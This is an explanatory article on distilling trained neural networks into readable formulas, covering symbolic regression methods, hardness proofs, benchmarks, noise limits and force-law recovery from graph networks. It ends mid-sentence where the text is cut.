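# Distilling trained neural networks into equations, programs, rules and other human-readable models

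## What it means to turn a trained network into a readable model

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's answers come close to the examples, and the resulting rule is spread across those numbers. Researchers call the network a black box when no person can follow how it works, even if it predicts well. Several lines of research try to replace it with something readable, such as an equation, a set of rules, a short program or a statement in ordinary words. Finding a formula that reproduces the input-output behaviour of a network, or of one part of it, is called symbolic distillation.

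### A network small enough to write out

A pendulum makes a convenient example. For small swings its period T, the time for one swing there and back, depends only on the length L of the cord and the strength of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Imagine a physicist who has never seen this formula. She has some thousands of timings, real and simulated, for cords of up to two metres under the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and Mars, and she trains a network to predict T from L and g. A very small one will do. The two inputs go to a layer of sixteen units. Each unit multiplies L by one number and g by another, adds a third, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

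h = max(0, w₁L + w₂g + b)

A final unit multiplies each of the sixteen results by another number, then adds up the products and one more constant. All these multipliers and constants are the network's 65 weights (specialists call the added constants biases). Larger networks stack many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. They also have components, which are blocks of layers with their own inputs and outputs. A researcher can record a component's inputs and outputs, then study it as if it were a separate network.

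Printing the 65 numbers would describe the network completely but would not explain it. One reason is that neither the size of a single weight nor its place in the list means anything by itself. If the physicist swaps two hidden units, together with the weights attached to them, she gets a different list but exactly the same predictions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of equivalent orderings as the product of the factorials of the layer widths, which is about 21 trillion for a single layer of sixteen units. She can also double every number leading into a unit and halve the number leading out of it without changing the output.

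The other reason is that people need a summary, and a list of weights is not one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone trained in the field understands those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Its builders can inspect every one, but they could not explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights. Research on the insides of networks has grown a great deal since then, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers can measure and replay every internal operation but have little agreement on a framework for making sense of them.

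### Law, function and mechanism

The question of what a network "has learned" has three meanings, and a good answer under one can be a bad answer under the others.

The physicist may want the law behind the data. This is a fact about pendulums, and it would hold if no one had ever trained a network. T = 2π√(L/g) is the law for small swings. Experiments with pendulums can refute it, and so can a derivation from the laws of motion. (At a swing of 60 degrees to each side the true period is about 7% longer than the formula gives, so even this law has a range.)

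She may instead want the function the network computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, mistakes included. The little network's units produce only straight ramps, which add up to a surface made of flat facets. Wherever there were training data, the facets lie close to the curved surface of the true law, 2π√(L/g), much as a geodesic dome lies close to a sphere, but the two functions are different. A formula for the network's function is right if it matches the network, whether or not it matches real pendulums.

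Or she may want the mechanism, the steps by which the network gets from input to output. Here the mechanism is sixteen ramps that switch on at different combinations of length and gravity, and no step takes a square root. A deeper network might reach nearly the same outputs by forming something close to the logarithms of L and g, subtracting, halving, and converting back. The two networks could agree to a hundredth of a second over the training range. The textbook formula would then describe the outputs of both very well but misdescribe the inner steps of the one built from ramps.

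These distinctions matter in practice, as three recent experiments show. In the plainest case Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. They then ran a symbolic regression on its answers, that is, a search for a short expression that fits them. The law here is x₀·x₁. The expression that their selection rule preferred was

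x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

which gives about 250,031 for 500 times 500. The correct product was among the candidates the search turned up, but it fitted the model's answers less well than the version with the correction. As a statement about multiplication the longer expression is false. As a statement about the function this model computes it may be the better one, since the model makes systematic errors. As a mechanism it has nothing behind it yet: that a sine helps to fit the errors is no evidence that the model calculates a sine.

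A network can predict a system's behaviour almost perfectly without learning the underlying law in a form that it can apply to a related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for unseen solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and fitted formulas to those forces. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's inverse-square law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The formula search was able to find the correct law, since it returned Newton's law every time when the researchers repeated the exercise with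 a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The clearest evidence on mechanism comes from a follow-up on the same problem, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers to continue planetary orbits, varying only how many past positions the network received. They then tested which physical quantities a simple linear formula could recover from its internal activity. With two past positions, the formula recovered the gravitational force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With a hundred, it recovered the force less accurately, at about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse at 0.998. The first network apparently computes a force and uses it to step forward, as Newton would, while the second apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler would. The ellipse-fitting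 network also predicted better, so choosing the more accurate network would have meant choosing the one further from the dynamical law. These tests can't establish that the networks work this way, because a network doesn't always use the quantities that can be read from its activity, a weakness that Vafa and colleagues had stressed. Liu and colleagues add that the test works only for someone who already knows which quantity to look for.

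### Fidelity, accuracy and complexity

A simpler model that someone fits to a network's outputs, in order to explain the network or to replace it, is a surrogate. There are two separate ways to mark it. Its accuracy is how closely it agrees with the data or the world. Its fidelity is how closely it agrees with the network. Write s for the surrogate, f for the network and y for the measured values; with squared error as the yardstick, over n inputs,

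accuracy error = (1/n) Σ (s(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

fidelity error = (1/n) Σ (s(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²

Only the last term differs, but it determines what a good score means. Suppose the network gives 2.03 seconds for a one-metre pendulum on Earth, where the true period is 2.006. The textbook formula is then accurate but slightly unfaithful to the network, while a messy polynomial that also gives 2.03 is faithful but slightly inaccurate. Someone looking for the physical law should prefer the formula, and someone auditing the network should prefer the polynomial.

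Published scores often measure only fidelity. Tan and colleagues, for example, compare two methods that fit a surrogate near a single input. LIME uses a linear model, and SLIME uses a formula. On eight datasets, SLIME agreed more closely with the black box than LIME did, but the comparison doesn't show whether the black box was right.

Both measures also depend on which inputs go into the sum. An input is out-of-distribution if it lies outside the range or kind of data on which the model was trained. An eight-metre pendulum is out-of-distribution for the physicist's network, which was trained on pendulums no longer than two metres. If the network's last facet continues at the slope the true curve has at two metres, the network will predict a period of 7.1 seconds on Earth. The formula gives 5.7 seconds, which is the true period. A surrogate that was both faithful and accurate on the training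 range is therefore still accurate at eight metres, but no longer faithful. That is good for physics, but a failure for an engineer who relied on the formula to predict the network's output.

Tan and colleagues found something similar with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The network predicted better than the formulas distilled from it on the one trajectory used for training, but the formulas had much lower error over 200 other trajectories.

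A formula is readable mostly because it is short. The physicist could write out her network's sixteen ramps and their sum as a single formula with perfect fidelity, but it would be too long to help anyone understand the network. The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes when the expression is drawn as a tree, with one node for each operation, variable and constant. T = 6.28√(L/g) has six: a multiplication, a constant, a square root, a division, L and g. The network written out has more than 200. The count is only a rough measure of what readers find hard, and users can adjust it. In the default settings of Tan and colleagues' software, a sine or an exponential counts as three.

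Since longer formulas can nearly always fit better, a search usually returns a range of candidates. Take just four pendulums, of half a metre and two metres, on the Earth and on the Moon, and fit the constant in each of these by least squares:

| Candidate | Nodes | Average error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 3.68 | 1 | 1.65 |
| T = 3.47√L | 4 | 1.55 |
| T = 6.66/√g | 4 | 1.23 |
| T = 6.28√(L/g) | 6 | 0 |

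The formula in √L alone can be discarded because the one in √g is no more complex and has a smaller error. The remaining three form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which any more accurate candidate is also more complex. An analyst who wants to describe the network replaces the measured periods with the network's outputs, and the front then shows the tradeoff between complexity and fidelity to the network. In both cases, a person or a scoring rule still has to choose one formula from the front.

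The sharp drop to zero in the last row, the kind that makes people believe they have found a law, appears only because the data include pendulums on the Moon. If all the pendulums had been on Earth, T = 2.006√L would have fitted just as well with two fewer nodes, but it would have been wrong on the Moon by a factor of about two and a half.

### The forms a readable model can take, and why people want one

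An equation suits smooth relations between a few measured quantities. A rule list or decision tree splits the cases by yes-or-no questions. For example, a pendulum on Earth has a period of under a second if its cord is shorter than a quarter of a metre, one to two seconds if the cord is between that and a metre, and so on. A few rules can sometimes cover a huge number of cases. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose, though they doubt that anything so compact exists for Go, or for every network. A program gives steps to carry out in order, so it suits a mechanism. A sentence in plain words ("four times the length, twice the period") is less precise but applies more widely, including to things that have no units. A conjecture is a general mathematical statement that the network's behaviour suggests and that a mathematician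 must then prove or refute.

The older motive for turning a network into a readable model is scientific. Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws implied Kepler's ellipses and also covered problems Kepler had never posed. Someone with a network that predicts well is roughly in Kepler's position, or perhaps a worse one, since Kepler could at least state his ellipse. Tan and colleagues describe the physicist's ideal as concise equations whose symbols have known physical meaning. They cite F = ma, which deliberately leaves out drag and relativity because those terms would usually reduce clarity more than they improved accuracy. Researchers also hope to learn something new. Tan and colleagues recount that earlier work of this kind produced a previously unknown formula for the density of dark matter that did better than the ones people had designed by hand.

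The other motive comes from AI safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), reports a proposal by Olah, who then led work on interpreting networks at OpenAI. People could train a model to predict, look inside it, and act on what they found there themselves, instead of building powerful systems that act in the world. Olah called this microscope AI, and compared it to having access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate rather than just using the tool. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) divided the idea into two steps. The first is to train a predictive model while checking that it performs no optimisation of its own. The second is to extract what it has learned about the data and use that to guide human decisions. The check concerns mechanism and the extraction seeks something like laws,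 so both kinds of reading would have to work on very large models. Olah imagined the result as a kind of reverse compilation of the network into code that people could understand, possibly as long as the whole Linux kernel. He also thought such microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves. Hubinger doubted that modelling can be cleanly separated from optimisation, and left open whether better human understanding would be enough for the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

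## How symbolic regression finds a formula, and why the search is hard

Ordinary regression starts from a formula with unknown constants, such as T = a + bL, and finds the values of those constants that best fit the data. Symbolic regression also has to find the form of the formula, which is hard mainly because so many forms are possible.

Take only the formulas that use five operations, each of them +, −, × or ÷. As a tree, such a formula has five branching points and six leaves, and there are 42 ways to arrange them (42 is the fifth Catalan number, which counts trees of this kind). Each branching point can hold any of the four operations, and each leaf can hold any of the available symbols. With three symbols, say L, g and one fixed constant, the total is

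42 × 4⁵ × 3⁶ ≈ 31 million

and with ten symbols it is

42 × 4⁵ × 10⁶ ≈ 43 billion

A computer that tests a million formulas a second would finish the shorter list in half a minute and the longer one in twelve hours. With ten operations instead of five, even three symbols give about 3 × 10¹⁵ formulas, which would take the same computer a century. Many are duplicates, such as L + g and g + L, but leaving them out only slows the growth. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) points out that scientists don't usually know a formula's constants in advance either, and once a constant can take any real value, there are infinitely many formulas, too many to list.

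### Breeding formulas

Symbolic regression usually searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a large collection of formulas, alters the better ones at random and repeats. John Koza popularised the technique for formulas in the early 1990s. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's program Eureqa made it practical for noisy scientific data around 2009, but Eureqa was commercial and closed-source, and scientists now seldom use it. PySR, a free program that Cranmer first released in 2020, is one of its successors.

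PySR begins with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each as small as 3.2 + L. It draws twelve formulas at random from a population and ranks them by how well they fit the data. It picks the best one with probability 0.9. If that one isn't picked, it picks the next best with probability 0.9, and so on down the list. It then copies the chosen formula and changes the copy.

Most changes are mutations of a single tree. Starting from 3.2 × L, a mutation might change 3.2 to 2.9, turn × into ÷, insert a square root above L, or replace a whole branch with one variable. A crossover takes two winners and swaps a branch between them. If one is 3.2 × √L and the other is L ÷ g, replacing the L in the first with the second gives 3.2 × √(L ÷ g), which has the form of the pendulum law. PySR's default settings use crossover in one step in a hundred.

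A mutated copy that fits worse than its parent still has a chance of entering the population. Before a correction for size, that chance is

exp(−(E_new − E_old) / ατ)

where E is the error, α is a fixed scale and τ is a "temperature" that falls from 1 to 0 during each round. Early in a round the search therefore wanders, and later it accepts little except improvements. New formulas replace the oldest members of the population and not the worst ones, which makes it harder for one lucky early formula to fill the population with its descendants. PySR also penalises whatever sizes of formula have recently been common, so that it keeps exploring both short and long ones.

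After some 300,000 such steps, the program simplifies every formula by algebra and refits its constants with BFGS, a standard method that uses the slope of the error to reduce it. Without refitting, a formula with the correct form can score worse than one with the wrong form. On the four pendulums of the earlier table, 3.2 × √(L ÷ g) has an average error of about 1.8 seconds, which is worse than the constant 3.68. It fits well only after refitting changes the 3.2 to 6.28. Simplifying too often would harm the search, because some good formulas evolve from useless ones. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero but can become x·x − x·y through a single mutation.

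Throughout the search, PySR stores the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity and copies some of these back into the populations. When the search ends, it takes the Pareto front from the stored formulas.

A common rule for choosing one formula from the front looks for the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. For two neighbours on the front, with errors E₁ and E₂ and complexities C₁ and C₂, the longer formula scores

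(ln E₁ − ln E₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose the physicist's stopwatch is slightly off, so that 6.28√(L/g) has an average error of 0.01 seconds instead of zero. Replacing the constant with 6.66/√g adds three nodes and lowers the error from 1.65 to 1.23, for a score of 0.1. Replacing that with 6.28√(L/g) adds two more nodes and scores 2.4. A ten-node formula that lowered the error to 0.009 would score only 0.03, so the rule selects the pendulum law. Because of the logarithm, halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one. But the selected formula can change when the user counts complexity differently, and nothing in the rule makes a high-scoring formula more likely to be true. Cranmer calls such criteria "somewhat arbitrary", and he examined the whole front when he compared programs.

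### Splitting the problem before searching

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) pointed out in *AI Feynman* that genetic search can fail because a formula that fits better isn't necessarily closer in form to the right one. If the true formula is a ratio of two expressions, each may be useless alone, and the algorithm will discard both before combining them. Their program, also called AI Feynman, instead tries to break a problem into smaller ones, relying on regularities that formulas in physics tend to have.

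The units on both sides of a formula must match. The program writes the units of each variable as a list of whole numbers and solves linear equations to find combinations of variables that have no units. For the pendulum, the only combination of L and g measured in seconds is √(L/g), so T divided by √(L/g) must be a constant, and the program only has to find its value.

The other tests need values of the function at points that nobody measured, so the program trains a network on the data and queries the network. To test for a symmetry it adds the same amount to two inputs. If the output hardly moves, the function depends only on their difference, and one new variable can replace the two. It makes similar tests for sums, products and ratios. To test whether a function of two variables is a product of two separate parts, it fixes typical values c₁ and c₂ and checks whether

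f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

holds to within ten times the network's own error. If it does, the program treats each part as a new problem and starts again on it. (A later method splits the search by fitting formulas to the components of a network built for the purpose.)

Newton's law of gravitation shows the steps together. The force depends on nine quantities (G, two masses and six position coordinates), which matching units reduces to six. The program then uses the network to find two symmetries, which arise because only differences between coordinates matter, and this leaves four quantities. It also uses the network to find that the ratio of the masses can be separated from the rest. It solves both remaining pieces by fitting polynomials, one of them after taking the reciprocal. On other problems it finishes by brute force, trying strings of symbols in order of length.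 It chooses among them by description length, which here combines a string's position in the list with the size of its errors.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It found all of them, and Eureqa found 71 (the paper's conclusion gives 68). They had tuned their program on those formulas, so the fairer test is a set of 20 harder ones that they chose afterwards. AI Feynman found 18 of these and Eureqa found three. Of the two that AI Feynman missed, one would have needed about two years of brute-force search and the other about a hundred times the age of the universe. Small choices of notation contributed to the second estimate, since the factor 4π alone took seven symbols.

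These successes depend on the formulas having the structure that the program looks for. On another published test set, made largely of arbitrary combinations of functions, the program found 66.7% of the formulas and Eureqa found 48.9%. The successes also depend on clean data. Many simple formulas needed only ten data points and could be found with 1% noise, but the nine-variable law of gravitation needed a million points and could be found with only 0.001% noise, because the symmetry tests work only if the network is extremely accurate. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reported that an improved version, which returns a Pareto front, typically withstands orders of magnitude more noise. Searches still depend on human preparation, and *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) names the expert's choice of coordinates as a limit on automated searches.

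### Networks that write formulas

Another approach does most of the work in advance. Developers generate billions of random formulas, compute a table of values for each, and train a transformer to output the formula when it receives the table. Given new data, the transformer writes a candidate within seconds, symbol by symbol, and an ordinary optimiser adjusts the constants. Some versions leave blanks for the constants, and others use the transformer to guide a longer search. (General-purpose language models can propose formulas too.)

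Cranmer tested one of these pretrained generators, SR-Transformer, against five other programs on data for nine laws that scientists first found empirically, among them Kepler's third law and Hubble's law. The data were either original measurements or simulations with noise. Of the five other programs, PySR and Operon use genetic programming. DSR trains a network by trial and error to write formulas for the problem at hand, QLattice samples formulas from a probability distribution that it keeps updating, and EQL trains a small network made of mathematical operations and prunes it down to an expression. Each program had five runs per law, with up to an hour on eight processor cores, and Cranmer judged by eye whether the right formula was on the front.

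| Program | Correct | Right except for a constant factor | No usable result | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 35 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DSR | 22 | 1 | 17 | 5 |
| Operon | 9 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| QLattice | 5 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| EQL | 0 | 0 | 29 | 16 |
| SR-Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Cranmer, who wrote PySR and designed the test, notes that he was more likely to run his own program without trouble. That advantage probably doesn't explain a score of zero out of 45, especially since Hubble's law, one of the test formulas, is a straight line through the origin. He suggests that real data differ too much from the random formulas used in training, and that interpolation suits formulas poorly, because x/y and x·y are one mutation apart but give very different values. No program found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. The result covers one pretrained model from 2022,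 and newer ones may do better.

Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues (2025) present a more recent network in the style of EQL in *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression*. Each layer has just four units, which compute a logarithm, an exponential, a sine and an unchanged copy. The network multiplies by computing exp(ln a + ln b), and heavy pruning is meant to leave a short formula. The authors report better results than their baselines on 61 of the AI Feynman formulas.

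### A proof of hardness, and its reach

All these programs are heuristics, which often work but aren't guaranteed to find the best formula. Researchers had long assumed that no fast method could offer that guarantee, and Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved it in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*.

Here, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers show how to quickly rewrite every case of a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also give a fast method for the old one.

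Virgolin and Pissis start from the unbounded subset sum problem. Given some whole-number weights and a target, can one reach the target exactly by adding up weights, using each as often as one likes? With weights 6, 9 and 20 the target 44 is possible (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20), but 43 is not. To turn this into symbolic regression, write a dataset with a single row, whose inputs are the weights and whose output is the target:

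x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20, y = 44

Now allow addition as the only operation, and no constants. Every possible formula adds up copies of the inputs, so it has the form

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃

where each m is a whole number, zero or more. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the target can be reached. The rewriting takes very little time, even for thousands of weights. A fast method that always found the formula with the smallest error would therefore settle every subset sum problem, so symbolic regression is NP-hard.

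The argument also holds when the search allows constants, as real searches do. With only a single row, "y = 44" would fit perfectly, so Virgolin and Pissis add a second row in which all the inputs and the output are zero. Any formula that fits the second row must have a constant of zero, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

The theorem concerns the worst cases, and the cases in the proof are very different from ordinary measurements such as a table of pendulum timings. Subset sum is easy when the target is small, because a computer can mark off every reachable total from 1 upwards, but it becomes hard when the numbers have a great many digits. The theorem also concerns only the smallest possible error on the given data, whereas a scientist will usually accept a slightly larger error for a much shorter formula. So it rules out (on the usual assumption) a fast method that never fails,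 but it leaves open how often a good program will fail on problems from science. Udrescu and Tegmark's results are better evidence on that question. Their program did well on formulas with units, symmetries and separable parts, and less well on arbitrary ones.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, objected that the earlier proof covers only sums, not expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³). They represent all formulas up to a certain depth as paths through one large layered graph, and compare finding the right formula to finding a tree of a given total weight in that graph, a version of the Steiner tree problem, which is known to be hard. Their objection is weaker than it looks, because the list of allowed operations is part of the input, so a method that solved every case would also have to solve the additions-only cases. The earlier proof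 does leave open whether the problem stays hard when the list must always include, say, multiplication and sines. The newer proof doesn't clearly settle this. Proving hardness requires showing how to rewrite every Steiner tree problem as a search for a formula, but Song and colleagues give this only one sentence and mostly explain how to do the reverse.

### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmark for symbolic regression programs is SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues launched in 2021. It compared 14 methods on 252 problems. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), 130 of these have a known formula and can test exact recovery, while the other 122 have none and can test only prediction and brevity. Virgolin and Pissis reported in 2022 that Operon led on accuracy, and that another genetic program, GP-GOMEA, was best at finding short,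 fairly accurate formulas. Operon recovered only nine of 45 in Cranmer's test, so leading on accuracy is a poor guide to whether a program will find the true formula.

The known formulas come mostly from the AI Feynman collection and are easier to recover than formulas in real research. Cranmer notes that the data include the physical constants as inputs, though the scientists who found these laws had to discover the constants too. The variables also take evenly spread random values, unlike laboratory measurements. Half of the prediction problems were variations on a single artificial family.

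Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) addressed several of these faults in *Call for Action*, a revision of SRBench with 25 methods, 24 datasets and 30 runs of each method on each dataset. Twelve of the datasets are for physical or empirical laws, and several of these use the historical measurements. The dataset for Kepler's law has six rows, one for each planet he knew, and the one for Bode's law has eight. The simulated datasets have between 1% and 20% noise. The main score is the share of runs that reach each level of accuracy on data not used in the search. No method was best on every dataset. On some problems, a program's default settings beat settings tuned to the data, so a ranking partly reflects how much tuning the organisers did.

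Few of these tests use many variables. None of the twelve law datasets has more than three inputs. The other twelve have up to 50, but no known formula to recover. In the count at the start of this section, going from three symbols to ten multiplied the number of formulas by almost 1,400. To narrow the search on wide tables, PySR first fits a set of decision trees, then searches only over the variables that are most important in those trees. This helps only if most of the variables are irrelevant. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a test of 12 methods on 28 datasets from a specialised field, cosmology, in which most of the methods did poorly.

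### When noise hides the formula

With thirty noisy rows, even a perfect search might fail, because the data might not single out the true formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*. They assume that a true formula produced the data and that each output carries random error of standard deviation s. They then give every formula m a description length, which for N data points and k fitted constants is approximately

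H(m) = (N/2) ln(mean squared error) + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p(m)

plus a term that is the same for all formulas. Here p(m) is how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the data, and simple formulas usually get more of it. The formula with the smallest H is the most probable one given the data. If that is the true formula, the data suffice to identify it. If some other formula has a smaller H, no method can identify the true one without further information, however much computing it uses.

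They tried this on artificial data from two formulas, each with two variables. For one formula, with 100 points per dataset, the true formula always ranked first when the noise was low. At a noise level of about 0.6, false formulas began to rank above it in some datasets, and above 2 they did so in nearly all. At still higher levels, the top-ranked formulas were mostly trivial, such as a constant.

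Comparing the true formula with a constant gives an upper limit on the noise:

s_max = √( δ² / ( (p_c/p_t)^(2/N) · N^((k−1)/N) − 1 ) )

Here δ² measures how much the true outputs vary over the range of the data, and p_c and p_t are the prior plausibilities of the constant and the true formula. For large samples, the limit grows roughly as the square root of N, so a hundred times as much data allows about ten times as much noise.

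For the pendulum, k is 1, and the periods in the earlier table have a standard deviation of about two seconds. Suppose the physicist considers the true formula 22,000 times less plausible in advance than a constant because it is longer. With ten timings spread over the same range, she cannot expect to identify it if her timing error exceeds about 0.8 seconds. With a hundred timings, the limit is about 4.4 seconds. The real limit may be lower, because the calculation ignores rivals such as 6.66/√g that could beat the true formula at a smaller timing error.

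The researchers also compared predictions from the formula with the shortest description against those from a neural network. At low noise, the formula predicted new points as well as the noise allowed, while the network stopped improving because it could not interpolate perfectly between the data points. At high noise, both predicted about as well as the noise allowed, even though the formula was usually not the true one. Good predictions on noisy data are therefore weak evidence that a formula is true.

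The limit also depends, through p_t, on what the researcher knew beforehand. If a physicist requires the units to match and allows only a pure number as the constant, the only possible form is c√(L/g). Timing errors can then make the estimate of c less accurate, but they can't change which formula is chosen.

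## Fitting equations to the parts of a network

Searching directly for a formula quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. One solution is to train a network whose parts each handle only a few variables, then search for a formula for each part. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* to recover the forces between simulated particles and find a new formula in cosmology. An inductive bias is an assumption that a learning system tends to make when several answers fit the data. The main one here is that the system being modelled consists of objects that interact in pairs.

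### A network made of separate functions

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which works on a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a simulation of planets, each planet is a node, and an edge links every pair. The network contains up to three functions, each of them a small neural network in its own right. The edge function E takes the properties of two planets, such as their positions and masses, and outputs a list of numbers, the message from one planet to the other. The network adds up all the messages that reach a planet. The node function N takes this sum, together with the planet's own properties, and outputs its acceleration. For planet i with properties vᵢ,

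aᵢ = N(vᵢ, Σⱼ E(vᵢ, vⱼ))

A global function combines all the nodes and messages into one property of the whole system, such as its energy, but the force experiments don't need this function.

This structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. The edge function could compute the force between two planets, the sum would be the net force on a planet, and the node function would just divide that by the planet's mass. But the training data contain only accelerations, so training doesn't require the messages to be forces.

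After training, the researchers record each function's inputs and outputs and search for a separate formula for each. They then replace the small networks with these formulas and refit the constants to the original data, because each formula approximates a function that itself only approximates the data, and the errors add up. The equation's form still comes from the network, but the constants are now fitted for accuracy on the data rather than fidelity to the network.

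Searching for each part separately saves an enormous amount of work. Suppose the true relation has the form

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

and that there are a billion candidates for f and another billion for g. In a joint search any f may go with any g, which makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network with this structure supplies separate inputs and outputs for f and for g, so the search only has to try 2 × 10⁹ formulas. At a million formulas a second, that is about half an hour instead of 32,000 years.

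Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on the raw data for six bodies under an inverse-square force, with every body's features as inputs. One formula it returned, for the acceleration of the second body, fitted poorly. It contained coordinates of the first, fourth and sixth bodies but not the position of the second.

### Why the messages can stand for forces

In the basic version each message has 100 components, far more than the two or three that a force has, so the network can spread the force over many components and mix it with other things. The researchers tried three ways of preventing this. The "bottleneck" version gives each message exactly as many components as the simulated space has dimensions. The L1 version keeps all 100 but adds a penalty of 0.01 times the total size of the components, averaged over the messages, to the training error. Components that don't improve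 the predictions shrink towards zero. The KL version draws each component at random from a distribution and penalises any difference between that distribution and a standard bell curve, so a component that carries no information becomes noise.

There is a mathematical reason to expect forces once the messages are small enough. Take one receiving body and, for simplicity, ignore its mass. Two neighbours exert forces F₁ and F₂ on it and send messages e₁ and e₂. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then

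N(e₁) = F₁, N(e₂) = F₂ and N(e₁ + e₂) = F₁ + F₂

and therefore

N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, meaning it multiplies the message by a fixed table of numbers. If messages and forces have the same number of components and N can be inverted, each message is also a linear transformation of the force. The argument cannot show that the messages are the forces themselves. A network with messages (Fx + Fy, Fx − Fy) would predict exactly as well as one with messages (Fx, Fy), because the node function can undo the mixing. If messages have 100 components, N can also discard most of what a message contains, so the messages need not resemble forces.

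To check this, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message components that varied most (or, for the KL version, were most informative) and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the R² of that fit. A tick means PySR then recovered the correct force law from the messages.

| Simulated force | 100 components, no penalty | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
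|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

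The bottleneck worked every time, but it requires someone to know in advance how many components the force has. The L1 penalty doesn't require this, and it worked for everything except electric charges, where it failed completely. The prediction errors didn't reveal this failure. On charges in two dimensions, the test error was 52 for the L1 network, 50 for the bottleneck network and 49 for the network with no limit. Someone studying an unknown force couldn't use the R² values to detect the failure either, because calculating them requires the true force. The last tick in the table is also less certain than it looks, because the paper lists a formula for that same case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, among its failures with Eureqa. Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when the method will succeed.

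### Reading a recovered force law

For springs in two dimensions, the search returned this formula for the main component of the L1 network's messages:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two bodies, and r is the straight-line distance. (The researchers calculated these from the raw coordinates to make the search easier.) Since 1.36 and 1.37 are nearly equal, the formula is close to

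(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) · (1 − 1/r) − 0.0025

The simulated springs have a natural length of 1, and their force has the components 2Δx(1 − 1/r) and 2Δy(1 − 1/r). The factor (1 − 1/r) in the fitted equation therefore matches the spring law. It is zero at the natural length, positive when the spring is stretched and negative when it is squeezed. The bracket in front mixes the two directions, as the argument above allows, so this message is about 0.30 times the horizontal force plus 0.68 times the vertical force. The small constant does not matter, because every body in the simulation has the same number of neighbours and the node function can subtract the total.

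A message can also differ from the force in a way that depends on the receiving body. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions the search returned

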